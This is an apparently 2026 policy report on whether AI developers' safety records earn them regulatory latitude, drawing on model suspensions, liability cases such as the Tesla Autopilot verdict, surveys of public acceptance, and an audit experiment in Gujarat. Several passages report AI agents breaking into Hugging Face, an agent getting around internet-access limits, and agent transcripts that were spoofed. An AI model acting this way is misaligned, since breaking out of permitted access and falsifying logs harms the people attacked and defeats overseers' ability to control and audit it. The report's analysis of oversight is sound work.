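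Officials responded mainly with inquiries. In September Senator Josh Hawley opened one into OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, and an official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, confirmed an investigation of several laboratories. According to Axios, the FTC investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach, so the disclosure can't have prompted it. Australia also held a hearing. Inquiries take up executives' time and may lead to penalties, but they don't stop a company from deploying its models. By early October none had led to a publicly known restriction on a model, whereas Cruise lost its driverless permits within a month of one crash.

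The companies imposed most of the limits themselves. OpenAI paused training aimed at deployment for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic halted outside tests of its models' cyber abilities and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. Meta delayed a model, citing safety and security. After another OpenAI agent got around limits on internet access in September, the company paused much of the work on its most capable models, and Reuters reported that it had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October.

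OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than two months after the Hugging Face breach. It classed Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber risk in its own safety framework. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and only a small group of testers can use the model's full abilities. No public order required these restrictions, but they closely resemble what the government had demanded for Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6.

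It is hard to say how voluntary such limits are, because officials have recently shown that they can take a model offline. Developers may have restricted themselves to avoid an order, in which case the threat of losing latitude made them more careful. Their own systems may also have alarmed them. The same uncertainty applies to their later promises of outside evaluation and to the White House accord they signed.

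### Whether reputation mattered

On one reading, reputation mattered little compared with capability and politics. Anthropic had worked with government testers for nearly two years and still lost its product within hours. OpenAI faced a similar restriction, though it had no similar dispute. The summer's breaches, the worst marks on either company's record, led to no comparable order.

Some of the officials' remarks also sound more like a quarrel than a risk assessment. "They screwed us," one told Axios (*They screwed us*, 2026), explaining that colleagues who had wanted to give Anthropic a chance now regretted it. Another source said that the company and the administration "speak in different languages". Officials were also annoyed that Anthropic had turned to a security expert they regarded as a political opponent. A White House official insisted that the Pentagon dispute had nothing to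 do with the June order.

Officials' complaints about trust concerned Anthropic's past conduct. They said that it had released Fable 5 knowing that a jailbreak was possible, and had let a foreign company with ties to the Chinese Communist Party use Mythos. A senior official told Fox Business that the company's unwillingness to address concerns had damaged the relationship (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, 2026). People close to Anthropic dispute almost all of this, saying that it revoked the foreign company's access without being threatened, answered the White House within 15 minutes and never refused to fix anything.

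If the officials' account is even partly right, Anthropic did have a reputation that mattered, but it was a bad reputation for how the company dealt with officials and had little to do with how much harm its systems had caused. Carpenter's model allows for this, since a regulator can know a company well and think poorly of it. This is discouraging for a developer deciding how much to spend on safety, because quick, deferential answers to officials might have protected Fable 5 better than another thousand hours of testing.

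### Whether cooperation shortened the suspension

The timing fits the idea that cooperation helped. Soon after the order, White House adviser David Sacks wrote that he hoped Anthropic would fix the problem and the government would then lift the control (InfoQ, 2026). Anthropic worked with officials on a fix, and the government allowed a partial return after 14 days and a full one after 18. In his letter, Lutnick credited the company's engagement. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the government would never have issued the order if Anthropic had moved at the start to fix the problem or pause access.

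The government had reasons to settle besides Anthropic's cooperation. Sacks had written that the administration wanted the matter resolved as soon as possible. American allies had lost a tool for defending their networks, a customer had sued, and the order's legal basis was weak. Any of these could have ended the suspension at about the same time. No company refused to cooperate and went to court instead, so there is no such case to compare with Anthropic's.

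If cooperation did shorten the suspension, Anthropic gained some latitude, because it got its product back sooner than it might have. But the company only returned to roughly where it had been on 11 June, with new duties, and did not get permission for anything riskier.

### Too few cases

The decisions in the table involve two developers and one administration. They also depend on one another, since the return of the models on 26 and 30 June followed from the order of 12 June, and that order probably influenced how OpenAI responded to the White House. In June Anthropic had an exceptionally capable model, poor relations with the government and a newly reported jailbreak all at once, so nobody can tell which of these possible causes mattered most.

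With so few cases, an explanation could easily fit by chance. Suppose a government restricts two of five releases, and an observer considers four explanations (capability, safety record, cooperation and politics), each of which predicts two restrictions. There are ten ways to choose two releases from five, so an explanation unrelated to the decisions has a one-in-ten chance of matching them. If the four are independent, the chance that at least one matches by luck is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%.

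The list of cases may also be incomplete. Is-informed letters are confidential, and the one to Anthropic became public only when Bloomberg published it on 16 June. Anthropic had to explain why a widely used product was suddenly unavailable. A developer that received a similar letter or a private request before launch could delay its model, and outsiders might never find out why.

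## What courts do with a safety record

US courts rarely decide in advance whether a company may deploy a product. More often, they decide what it must pay after its product has hurt someone. The lawsuits over the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic were unusual because they asked judges to review a government's refusal to use a product. In a lawsuit over harm, a good safety record could earn the company a milder sanction, because it might win a case it would otherwise lose, or pay less if it loses. Judges also publish their reasons, so outsiders can see more of how a record affects the outcome than they can with a confidential letter from the Commerce Department.

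In a typical American product case, the jury decides whether the product was defective, based on the evidence the judge allows. The company may offer years without accidents to show that the product was safe, while the injured person may offer earlier incidents to show that the company knew of the danger, which lawyers call notice. Earlier conduct can also lead to punitive damages, an extra sum meant to punish the company and deter others.

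### A history without accidents

In *Forrest v. Beloit Corporation* (2005), Judge Smith explains when a manufacturer may tell a jury that nobody has been hurt before. Paul Forrest's arm got caught between two rollers of a machine at the paper mill where he worked. Two men who had worked there for 17 and 35 years testified that they knew of no similar accident on that machine. Beloit, which made the machine, told the jury that Forrest's accident was the only one known in 36 years, and the jury found for Beloit.

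The appeals court ordered a new trial because the judge should not have let the jury hear this testimony. According to Smith, a company usually has to establish three things before it can use such a history:

- **Similarity:** the history concerns substantially identical products used in similar circumstances.
- **Breadth:** the court knows how many units the company sold and how much people used them.
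- **Awareness:** the company would probably have known about earlier accidents.

Beloit's former chief engineer had admitted that he knew of no records of complaints or accidents involving these machines. Smith points out that a witness who hasn't heard of an accident can't prove that none happened, and that a victim can hardly rebut the claim if the manufacturer kept no records. Any product that injures people also has a first victim, and a history without injuries may include many near misses.

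Three years later, the same appeals court ruled for a manufacturer. Matthew Harold fell off his ladder and broke two fingers when his drill bit jammed in a concrete ceiling, and a jury awarded him about $492,500. The trial judge had excluded two Black & Decker databases, one of 13 months of calls to a complaints line and the other of 12 years of claims against the company. Judge Roth (2008) held in *Harold v. Black & Decker U.S., Inc* that the jury should have heard this evidence, because the company had sold thousands of functionally identical tools and kept comprehensive records. The court ordered a new trial, though its opinion is not binding precedent.

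The drill may have been no safer than the rollers, but its manufacturer could show that it would have heard about accidents. This requirement gives companies some reason to log complaints carefully, but it doesn't guarantee that a safety history is strong evidence. Smith cites one court that admitted the history of 87 products sold over 15 years, and another that admitted the history of nearly 1.9 million cars over eight years. The second history is far stronger evidence about a rare defect.

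### Earlier incidents as notice

The best-known AI case in which earlier incidents mattered concerns Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. In April 2019, George McGee dropped his phone while driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, and bent down to look for it. According to the Daily Record's *Judge upholds $243M verdict against Tesla over fatal Autopilot crash* (2026), he drove through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the SUV, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Angulo and the estate of Benavides Leon argued that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive and could be used on roads it wasn't designed for.

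The plaintiffs suing Tesla wanted the jury to hear about other Autopilot crashes. In the *Order on Admissibility of Other Accidents* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025), Judge Beth Bloom required them to show that the crashes were substantially similar and recent enough, and that their value as evidence outweighed the risk of prejudice. She admitted evidence of three crashes from the previous three years, all involving distracted drivers. Tesla objected that the cars had different hardware and software, that the other drivers had their hands off the wheel, and that only McGee, the driver in this case, was pressing the accelerator. Bloom decided that the jury could consider these differences when weighing the evidence.

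The judge excluded another 229 crashes because the plaintiffs hadn't given the car models, the dates or any changes to Autopilot's design. A week later, during the trial, she partly reversed this ruling in *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2025). The jury could now hear about a group of 211 frontal crashes in an NHTSA report, but only those that happened before McGee's. The plaintiffs could use them only to show that Tesla knew of the danger, and courts require less similarity between crashes for that purpose. NHTSA's findings also helped the plaintiffs, because the agency had found the same problem with inattentive drivers in every model, year and software version.

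Judges can also limit how many incidents a jury hears about. In a case over a fatal Ford rollover, the plaintiffs asked to present evidence of 110 similar crashes, and the judge allowed 50 (Curley, 2025, *Ford Fails To Block Evidence Of Other Crashes In Death Trial*).

Whether a court admits an incident report can also depend on who wrote it. Federal law keeps the accident reports of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) out of civil lawsuits, partly so that the board can speak freely about how to prevent the next accident. Bloom excluded even the board's reports on other crashes, but allowed NHTSA reports and the factual reports of individual NTSB investigators. An AI regulator that wanted developers to be candid about incidents might ask for similar protection, although this would make victims' cases harder to prove.

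### Punitive damages and the Tesla verdict

Under Florida law, a carmaker owes punitive damages only if it showed a reckless disregard for human life equivalent to manslaughter. Before the trial, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida (2025) found enough evidence to let a jury decide whether Tesla had shown such disregard. After an earlier fatal crash in 2016, the NTSB had recommended that Tesla restrict Autopilot to the conditions it was designed for. According to an expert for the plaintiffs, Tesla had the technology to restrict Autopilot on the road where McGee crashed, but chose not to.

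The plaintiffs also argued that a safety report on Tesla's website misrepresented how often Autopilot users had accidents. Lawyers are therefore likely to check a flattering safety record that a developer publishes, and misleading figures could leave the developer worse off than if it had published nothing.

In August 2025 a jury found Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal Autopilot crash. It awarded $19.5 million to Benavides Leon's estate, $23.1 million to Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages, according to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*. The punitive damages were more than four-fifths of the total. Tesla had earlier refused to settle for $60 million, Electrek (2026) reports.

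Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. The company blames McGee's recklessness, and in November it was still urging the appeals court to throw out the verdict (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). It also claims that a pre-trial agreement limits punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, which would reduce the punitive award from $200 million to about $128 million.

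Business groups led by the US Chamber of Commerce say the $243 million verdict against Tesla could stifle innovation (Kang 2026, *Tesla's $243M Crash Verdict Can't Stand, Biz Groups Say*). An association of plaintiffs' lawyers replies that such verdicts encourage companies to make safer products (Curley 2026, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*). Both sides have an interest in the outcome, and one verdict can't show which is right.

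It is also hard to tell how much the earlier crashes influenced the jury. The plaintiffs' lawyers argued that even the name "Autopilot" misled people (Fortune, 2025). The victims were bystanders, who may have attracted more sympathy than a careless driver would. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* reports that the jury cleared Tesla in the first trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot, and that the driver in that crash had been drinking.

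A clean record can help with punitive damages as well. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court told judges reviewing such awards to consider whether the misconduct was repeated or isolated. It added that few awards of ten or more times the compensatory damages would be constitutional. A company with no earlier incidents can argue that its misconduct was isolated and the award should be smaller, but only after a jury has found that it deserves punishment.

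### Compliance with safety standards

Meeting a safety standard helps a defendant but usually doesn't protect it completely. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, a jury may consider that a product complied with a safety regulation and still find it defective. Federal law on vehicle safety likewise allows people to sue over a car that met every federal standard.

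Compliance may offer better protection against punitive damages. In 2019, a few months before McGee's crash, Jeremy Banner died when his Tesla hit a truck's trailer while he was using Autopilot. In February 2025, a Florida appeals court overturned a ruling that would have let his estate seek punitive damages, according to WUWF (2025). The court considered Autopilot state of the art and found that it met all industry and regulatory standards.

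Tesla argued that this decision should protect it in the Benavides case too. Bloom disagreed, because the Banner case was at an earlier stage and its record apparently lacked important evidence. The Benavides plaintiffs had evidence that Tesla knew of the danger and could have fixed it, and that other carmakers had avoided it. The Banner crash was also one of the three that Bloom let the jury hear about, so it could help show that Tesla had been warned, even though Tesla had escaped punitive damages for it.

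AI developers have few binding technical standards to comply with, so compliance is likely to be a weaker defence for them than for carmakers. Certification under the original version of California's SB 813 would have strengthened that defence. Without such a law, a developer can cite its compliance with a voluntary standard as evidence of care, but it will probably struggle to defend itself if the standard didn't cover a danger it knew about.

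### Models that change every few months

Developers update AI models far more often than manufacturers redesign paper machines, which makes it harder to use a clean history in court. Smith mentions a shotgun manufacturer that couldn't tell the jury how many guns it had sold without injury, because it hadn't shown that they all had substantially the same trigger mechanism. An AI developer might similarly have to show that an update left the relevant part of its system unchanged. This could be feasible for a separate filter that blocks dangerous requests, but it would be much harder for the model itself, since retraining can change its behaviour in unintended ways.

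An update is less likely to stop plaintiffs from using old incidents. If an earlier version encouraged users to harm themselves and the new one sometimes does too, plaintiffs can argue that the defect is substantially the same. Bloom accepted this kind of argument for Autopilot crashes across different software versions. So a developer could lose the benefit of its clean history with each new model while its known incidents still count against it. However, the rules for the two kinds of evidence come partly from different appeals courts, and judges have a lot of discretion in applying them.

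The awareness condition is also hard for AI developers to meet. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers may have a record of every conversation, but it often can't tell whether a user followed bad medical advice and became ill. A developer whose model anyone can download knows even less. Either company might honestly report no accidents and still fail to convince a judge that it would have heard of them.

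Warnings that a company receives after selling a product can also count if it can still update the product. Bloom noted that Tesla could have changed Autopilot over the internet at almost any time before McGee's crash, so what it learned after selling him the car could be relevant. The same reasoning would apply at least as strongly to a chatbot that runs on the developer's own servers.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida let a mother go ahead with her lawsuit against the company behind a chatbot app over her son's suicide. The judge treated the app as a product for some of her claims, and if other courts agree, the rules about earlier accidents could apply to chatbots too. At that early stage, the judge didn't settle which earlier incidents a jury could hear about.

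### The value of a clean record

A known incident can cost a developer much more in court than a clean record can save it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer faces a $40 million claim and has a 50% chance of losing, so its expected cost is $20 million. If a clean record lowers the chance of losing to 40%, it saves the developer $4 million on average. Even a record that guaranteed victory would save only $20 million. But suppose the developer knew of a similar incident and did nothing. If that raises its chance of losing to 60%, and losing brings a 50% chance of owing another $200 million in punitive damages, its expected cost rises to $84 million.

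A developer can avoid much of the extra cost by fixing flaws once it learns of them. Punitive damages therefore work somewhat like the pollution rule that fines a plant only for failing to invest after a violation. But they could tempt a developer to avoid learning about its flaws. The awareness condition counters this, because a developer that doesn't look for accidents may be unable to rely on a clean history. The Florida court in the Banner case also asked what Tesla reasonably should have known, so ignorance may not be a defence.

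Courts give developers a strong reason to act on known dangers, but a much weaker reason to maintain a long, clean safety record. Winning in court doesn't give a developer permission to deploy anything riskier.

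## Surveys and experiments on public acceptance

Unlike jurors, who hear only the incidents a judge admits, the public can hold anything it has heard against a company. Officials would find it easier to permit a riskier system if a good safety record made people more willing to accept one. Psychologists have tested several parts of this idea, mostly by asking people about hypothetical power plants, cars and chatbots.

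### Good news and bad news

In *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy*, Slovic (1993) asked 103 students to imagine 45 news stories about a nuclear power plant near their home. The students said whether each story would raise or lower their trust in the plant's managers, and by how much on a scale from 1 to 7. Bad news had much stronger effects than good news. A year without reported safety problems raised trust only slightly, far less than a cover-up of a possible problem lowered it. The only good news with a large effect was that a board of local citizens and environmentalists had gained the legal power to shut the plant down.

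Slovic concluded that trust is easier to destroy than to create. This asymmetry may be rational. In the earlier example of careful and careless developers, one bad year cancelled out about 24 clean ones, even for an observer who reasoned perfectly. The stories also weren't equally informative, since a cover-up is evidence about managers' honesty and people learn very little from a quiet year.

In a survey of 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food, Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004) also found that bad news had more effect than good news. They point out that British opinion was already hostile to such food, so bad news may have had more effect partly because it agreed with what people believed. *New Information and Social Trust* (2002) reports two surveys, on nuclear power and the food supply, in which people's reactions depended both on whether the news was good or bad and on how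 much they already trusted the industry.

If trust persists in this way, a good reputation might soften the public's reaction to a developer's next incident. That would help the developer keep its existing permissions but wouldn't necessarily make anyone more willing to grant new ones.

### How safe people say automated cars must be

*How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?* (Liu, Yang and Xu, 2019) surveyed 499 people in China about traffic risks of different sizes, such as one death a year for every 10,000 people. Some respondents imagined cars driven by humans, and others imagined self-driving cars. The researchers estimated how high a risk a given share of people would accept for each kind of car. Comparing these estimates showed that respondents implicitly wanted self-driving cars to be four to five times as safe as human drivers, which means 75% to 80% fewer deaths.

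In *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, Liu, Wang and Vincent repeated the survey with 549 people in South Korea and also analysed lesser harms. The table shows how many times safer than human-driven cars automated cars had to be, averaged over several levels of public acceptance.

| Harm | South Korea | China |
|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Injury | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| Death | 5.5 | 4.7 |

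Interviewers found most of these people in parks, shopping malls and similar places, so the samples don't represent either country. Still, the demands can be met. If Waymo's claim of 94% fewer serious-injury collisions is right, its cars are about 17 times as safe as human drivers on that measure. That should already satisfy people who believe the claim and meant what they said in such surveys.

Americans also set high standards. In *How safe is safe enough?*, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) asked a nationally representative sample how safe a ride-hailing car would have to be before they would use it. They analysed answers from 1,745 people, half of whom considered an automated car and half a human driver. Only 11% would have ridden in an automated car that had 10% fewer accidents than the average driver.

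One reason seems to be that people overrate their own driving. The median respondent thought 66% of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did. People who rated themselves highly also demanded more of an automated car, which makes some sense if the alternative is driving themselves. In a second survey, of 896 people, the median respondent claimed to be safer than 76% of American drivers.

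The other reason is that people hold machines to a higher standard. In a third study, 1,925 online workers wanted, on average, an automated car to be safer than 79% of drivers, but a human driver to be safer than only 68%. Telling participants that people tend to overrate themselves lowered their opinion of their own driving by about 12 percentile points. It also lowered the safety they demanded of human drivers, but had no significant effect on what they demanded of automated cars. This suggests that overconfidence may be less of a cause than the first two surveys implied. The study took place in May 2018, soon after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, so distrust may have been unusually high.

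Shariff and colleagues doubt that companies gain much by advertising safety. They cite experiments in which people awarded higher punitive damages for a fire caused by a smoke alarm than for one caused by a refrigerator, because the alarm was supposed to protect its owner. People also preferred a vaccine with a 2% chance of not working to one with a 1% chance of not working and a 0.01% chance of causing harm. The second vaccine is about half as likely to have a bad outcome, but being harmed by a vaccine feels like a betrayal. By the same logic, an AI developer known for caution might face more anger after an incident than a rival that had never promised much.

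### When one system's failure counts against others

A developer also has to worry about other companies' failures. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 experiments, with 3,724 participants in total, on mistakes in government services. Typically, participants read that either an algorithm or a person had miscalculated benefits in one US state. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely another algorithm or another person was to make such mistakes in a different state.

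People thought the second algorithm was more likely to fail than the second person. In a representative sample of 300 Americans, the average ratings were 4.81 for the algorithm and 4.30 for the person. A sample of 202 people who worked or had trained in technology showed a similar gap, and in another experiment people who knew more about AI were no less prone to generalise. This appears to be because people see algorithms as much alike. When Longoni and colleagues asked how similar the members of each group were, algorithms scored 5.60 out of 7 and people 4.46.

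These comparisons lack a group that read about no failure, so part of the gap might come from an existing low opinion of algorithms. One experiment makes this less likely to be the main explanation. When some participants were told that states used different contractors and that their algorithms therefore had very little in common, the rating for the second algorithm fell from 5.28 to 4.64, close to the 4.45 for a person.

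This is encouraging for a careful developer, because it suggests that people can tell AI systems apart if given a reason to. But the message was strong, and it might not be true of frontier models, which developers train in broadly similar ways.

People also expected fewer mistakes when a person would make the final decision. After they read about one algorithm's failure, their average rating of expected mistakes was 5.39 for another algorithm working alone and 4.30 for one that only assisted a person. Some of that difference is reasonable, since a person might catch mistakes. But the latitude developers want is often permission to remove that person, so other companies' failures may most hurt the requests developers care about most.

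Longoni and colleagues also compared algorithms with brands. Among 299 participants, the expected failure averaged 4.21 for a second brand, 4.46 for a second person and 5.14 for a second algorithm. So a scandal at one company might do little harm to its competitors. However, participants assumed that people had made most of the brand's mistakes. The news that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face was about both a company and an AI system, and it is unclear which the public would generalise from.

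*The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) reports experiments that include a comparison without wrongdoing. Participants read about an AI or human assistant at work that either deliberately installed malicious software, to have an excuse for falling behind, or installed ordinary software. In the first study, with 720 people, the bad behaviour worsened opinions of chatbot assistants and of human assistants in general by similar amounts.

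In the second study, the assistant was named Ezal, and all 684 participants judged both AIs and humans in general. Ezal's misconduct still counted against AIs in general when Ezal was an AI, but it didn't count against humans in general when Ezal was human. Naming the AI evidently didn't stop people from blaming other AIs. However, the story didn't identify Ezal's developer, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would also blame AIs from a different developer.

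People may also draw the wrong conclusions from AI failures. Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024) quotes an economics paper which found that people expect the same tasks to be hard for AI as for humans. They read too much into an AI's failure at tasks humans find easy and its success at tasks humans find hard. A robotaxi stuck behind a traffic cone might therefore harm a company's reputation more than a subtle but much more dangerous fault.

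When people blame AI developers for each other's failures, a good safety record earns a developer less latitude, as in Tirole's model of collective reputation. None of these experiments tested whether people spread credit as readily as blame, so it isn't known whether one developer's good record helps the others.

### Polls on robotaxis and AI companies

Most people in the older surveys had never seen a robotaxi. According to Shariff and colleagues, the American Automobile Association (AAA) found that the share of Americans too afraid to ride in an automated car rose from 63% in late 2017 to 73% in April 2018. In AAA's 2025 survey, about six in ten drivers were still afraid, and only 13% said they would trust such a car. National opinion was little better than in 2017, even though Waymo had completed millions of trips in between.

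Opinion in San Francisco seems to have changed much more. GrowSF, a local political group, reported in July 2025 that 67% of the city's voters supported robotaxis, up from 44% in 2023. The two sets of polls ask different questions, and someone can be afraid to ride in a robotaxi but still be happy for others to ride in one. But we would expect a large local change and a small national one if living with the cars affects opinion more than published crash rates do, since people everywhere can read those rates.

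Waymo's record may still have mattered, because residents would probably have been less tolerant if its cars had kept hurting people. Cruise's departure could also explain some of the change, since its cars were blocking streets in 2023 and had gone by 2025. Or people may have got used to robotaxis. Familiarity in Carpenter's sense can help a company with a regulator whatever its record, and something similar could be true with residents.

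There is much less evidence on whether the incidents of 2026 changed trust in particular AI companies. A useful poll would have to be large and repeat a question asked about each company before July. With 1,000 people in each of two polls, a company's rating could move by about four percentage points by chance alone. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all disclosed breaches within a short time, so there are few large developers without a disclosed breach that summer to compare them with. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was also in the news, and it may have raised or lowered people's opinion of the company depending on their politics.

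### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have varied an AI developer's safety record and then measured support for letting it deploy something riskier. *Institutional factors driving citizen perceptions of AI in government* (Schiff, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on police use of AI with 4,200 people, but it varied the institution. For example, it compared a local sheriff with the FBI, and software that predicts crime with software that looks for misconduct by officers.

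The closest evidence comes from the South Korean part of Liu and colleagues' work on acceptable risk. Students rated their willingness to ride in a taxi from 1 to 10. A taxi with an average human driver scored about 6.1, and an equally safe automated taxi scored 4.6. In a separate group of 120 people, an automated taxi that was five times as safe scored 5.6. That was not significantly different from the human driver's score, though a sample this small could easily miss a modest difference. People still reported more fear of the safer automated taxi than of the human-driven one.

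A better safety level can make people more willing to use a product, in this case by about one point out of ten. But the researchers, who had no reason to exaggerate, told participants how safe the taxi was, whereas a developer has to persuade people that its figures are true. Participants were also deciding whether to ride in the taxi themselves, not whether its maker should be allowed to try something more dangerous.

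A fairly simple experiment could directly test whether a good safety record increases public support. Researchers could describe a developer that wants to give an AI agent control of customers' bank accounts, and randomly vary whether participants read that its earlier agents had caused few incidents or many over the same number of tasks. A third group could read about a developer with no record, to separate the effect of a good record from the effect of having any record. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in support from 50% to 55%, the study would need about 1,600 people in each group.

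### From attitudes to permits

People tolerate risks in practice that they reject in surveys. In the first of Liu and colleagues' studies, half of the South Korean participants said they would accept no more than about one death a year per 100,000 people from human-driven traffic. The actual rate was 8.5, yet South Koreans kept driving. A survey in which most people reject an automated car is therefore poor evidence that they would refuse to use it, or would punish an official who allowed it.

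Officials may not need the public's approval. California let Cruise and Waymo charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco in August 2023, and fewer than half of the city's voters supported robotaxis that year, according to GrowSF. Support grew afterwards, so it can't have been a condition for the permission. Staff who decided the later requests considered whether the paperwork met the rules, which left little room for public opinion.

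Public opinion probably matters more when officials have discretion and the public is paying attention. In the drug studies, approvals came faster for drugs that treat diseases often in the news, and in Leaver's model, officials who worry about their next job try to avoid complaints. If bad news affects trust as strongly as Slovic found, such officials have more to lose by approving a system that later fails than to gain by rewarding a developer with a clean record. The governor appoints California's utilities commissioners for six-year terms, so they are better protected from an angry public than a mayor is.

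## Evidence on audits of safety records

A good safety record can earn a developer latitude only if outsiders believe it, and AI developers keep most of their own records. Cruise's incomplete account of its 2023 crash shows how much a regulator can miss when it relies on the company for information. Auditors could check such records, but a developer that hires its own auditor may pick a lenient one. The best evidence comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, where economists changed who chose and paid the auditors, then examined both the auditors' reports and the factories' pollution.

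### Auditors hired by the plants they audit

In 1996 the Gujarat High Court ordered highly polluting plants to submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant hired and paid a private firm, which visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured the pollution in the plant's air and wastewater, and reported to the plant and the state regulator. The court's safeguards included barring firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row and allowing the regulator to decertify auditors that filed false reports.

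The regulator, the auditors and the plants all agreed that the audit system's reports were unreliable by the time Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues studied it in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost roughly 40,000 rupees, but plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit on average. At that price, many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements.

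The researchers worked with the regulator to test a different system on 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly assigned about half of the plants to new rules for 2009 and 2010:

- The researchers chose each plant's auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover an honest audit and leave a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
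- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The other plants kept the old system. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of those plants, without warning the auditors.

### How reports and pollution changed

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in the air, and that 73% were just below it, at 75% to 100% of the limit. In the repeat readings, 59% of plants exceeded the limit. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance. The new rules reduced that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

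Reported passes were more reliable under the new rules. Under the old system, about 56% of readings met the limits, but auditors reported that about 85% did. If auditors never invented a violation, only 66% of reported passes were genuine, so the regulator learned little from a pass beyond what it could have guessed. Under the new rules, about 92% of reported passes were genuine.

Some firms audited plants under both systems at the same time. Under the new rules, their reports were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance, so the improvement can't have come just from more honest firms joining the experiment. But some false reporting remained. Auditors still placed 39% of plants just below the particle limit, compared with 14% in the repeat readings.

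About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limits hardly changed, which Duflo and colleagues attribute to the regulator reserving its harshest penalties for plants far above the limits. The estimate depends partly on extremely high readings from a few plants under the old system. Capping the top 1% of readings reduces the effect to 0.11 standard deviations, although the researchers give good reasons to think the extreme readings were genuine.

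More accurate audits therefore led plants to pollute less, much as Holmström's model predicts for a more precise record, but the plants were avoiding penalties rather than earning permission to do more. The threat of penalties was real, since the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the plants in the year before the experiment.

The experiment tested the four changes together, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began earning bonuses for accuracy, which suggests that the bonuses had an effect of their own. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the changes depend on one another. If plants can choose their auditors, auditors still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even with repeat checks. And if nobody checks the readings, a well-paid auditor can still take a bribe.

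The conflict of interest isn't confined to Gujarat, though auditors in other countries and industries might be more honest. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two credit-rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings of the same company differed more when the agency paid by companies seemed to have more business at stake.

### Safety policies that developers grade themselves

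The original version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, was built on if-then commitments, according to the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. If a model reached a certain level of dangerous capability, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic would have to introduce stricter safeguards. Anthropic itself declared whether a model had reached that level, and there was no outside auditor comparable to those in Gujarat.

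Under Anthropic's earlier policy, reaching a capability threshold could require very expensive safeguards or even a pause, so the company had a reason not to declare that a model had reached one. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* lists this among the reasons Anthropic gave for rewriting the policy in February 2026. Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the rewrite, has also described the pressure to declare dangerous capabilities absent. The admission is fairly credible because it is embarrassing to the company. It doesn't mean that Anthropic misreported any model. The results of capability tests are often open to interpretation, so a company can lean towards the convenient reading without falsifying anything.

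The new version reduces this pressure partly by making fewer firm commitments. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI policy, objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic abandoned several earlier promises, including one not to proceed if doing so would be dangerous. A record of compliance with such a policy is hard to interpret, because a developer can avoid a violation by changing a rule it would otherwise have to break. Still, such policies may influence later rules. Karnofsky writes in his post on the new version that he had hoped governments would treat companies' voluntary practices as a minimum for regulation.

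### The investigation of the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI let three outsiders investigate its agents' attack on Hugging Face. Two worked for METR, and the third came from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research on a contract with METR. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. They published their findings on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's report.

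noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that METR did the work without payment, which removed one conflict of interest. But OpenAI still controlled access to its offices and could redact the report. METR dealt with this by stating that, except where the report noted otherwise, OpenAI had redacted nothing else that was important to its conclusions. Readers couldn't see what was missing, but they had an outsider's word that it didn't change the findings.

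Six days was a short time to investigate agents that had exchanged more than 70,000 messages. Three people working eight hours a day would have had about seven seconds per message, so they could have read only a sample closely. The logs weren't fully reliable either, since noze reports that 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed. Unlike a factory chimney, AI agents might falsify their own readings, and auditors have to consider that possibility.

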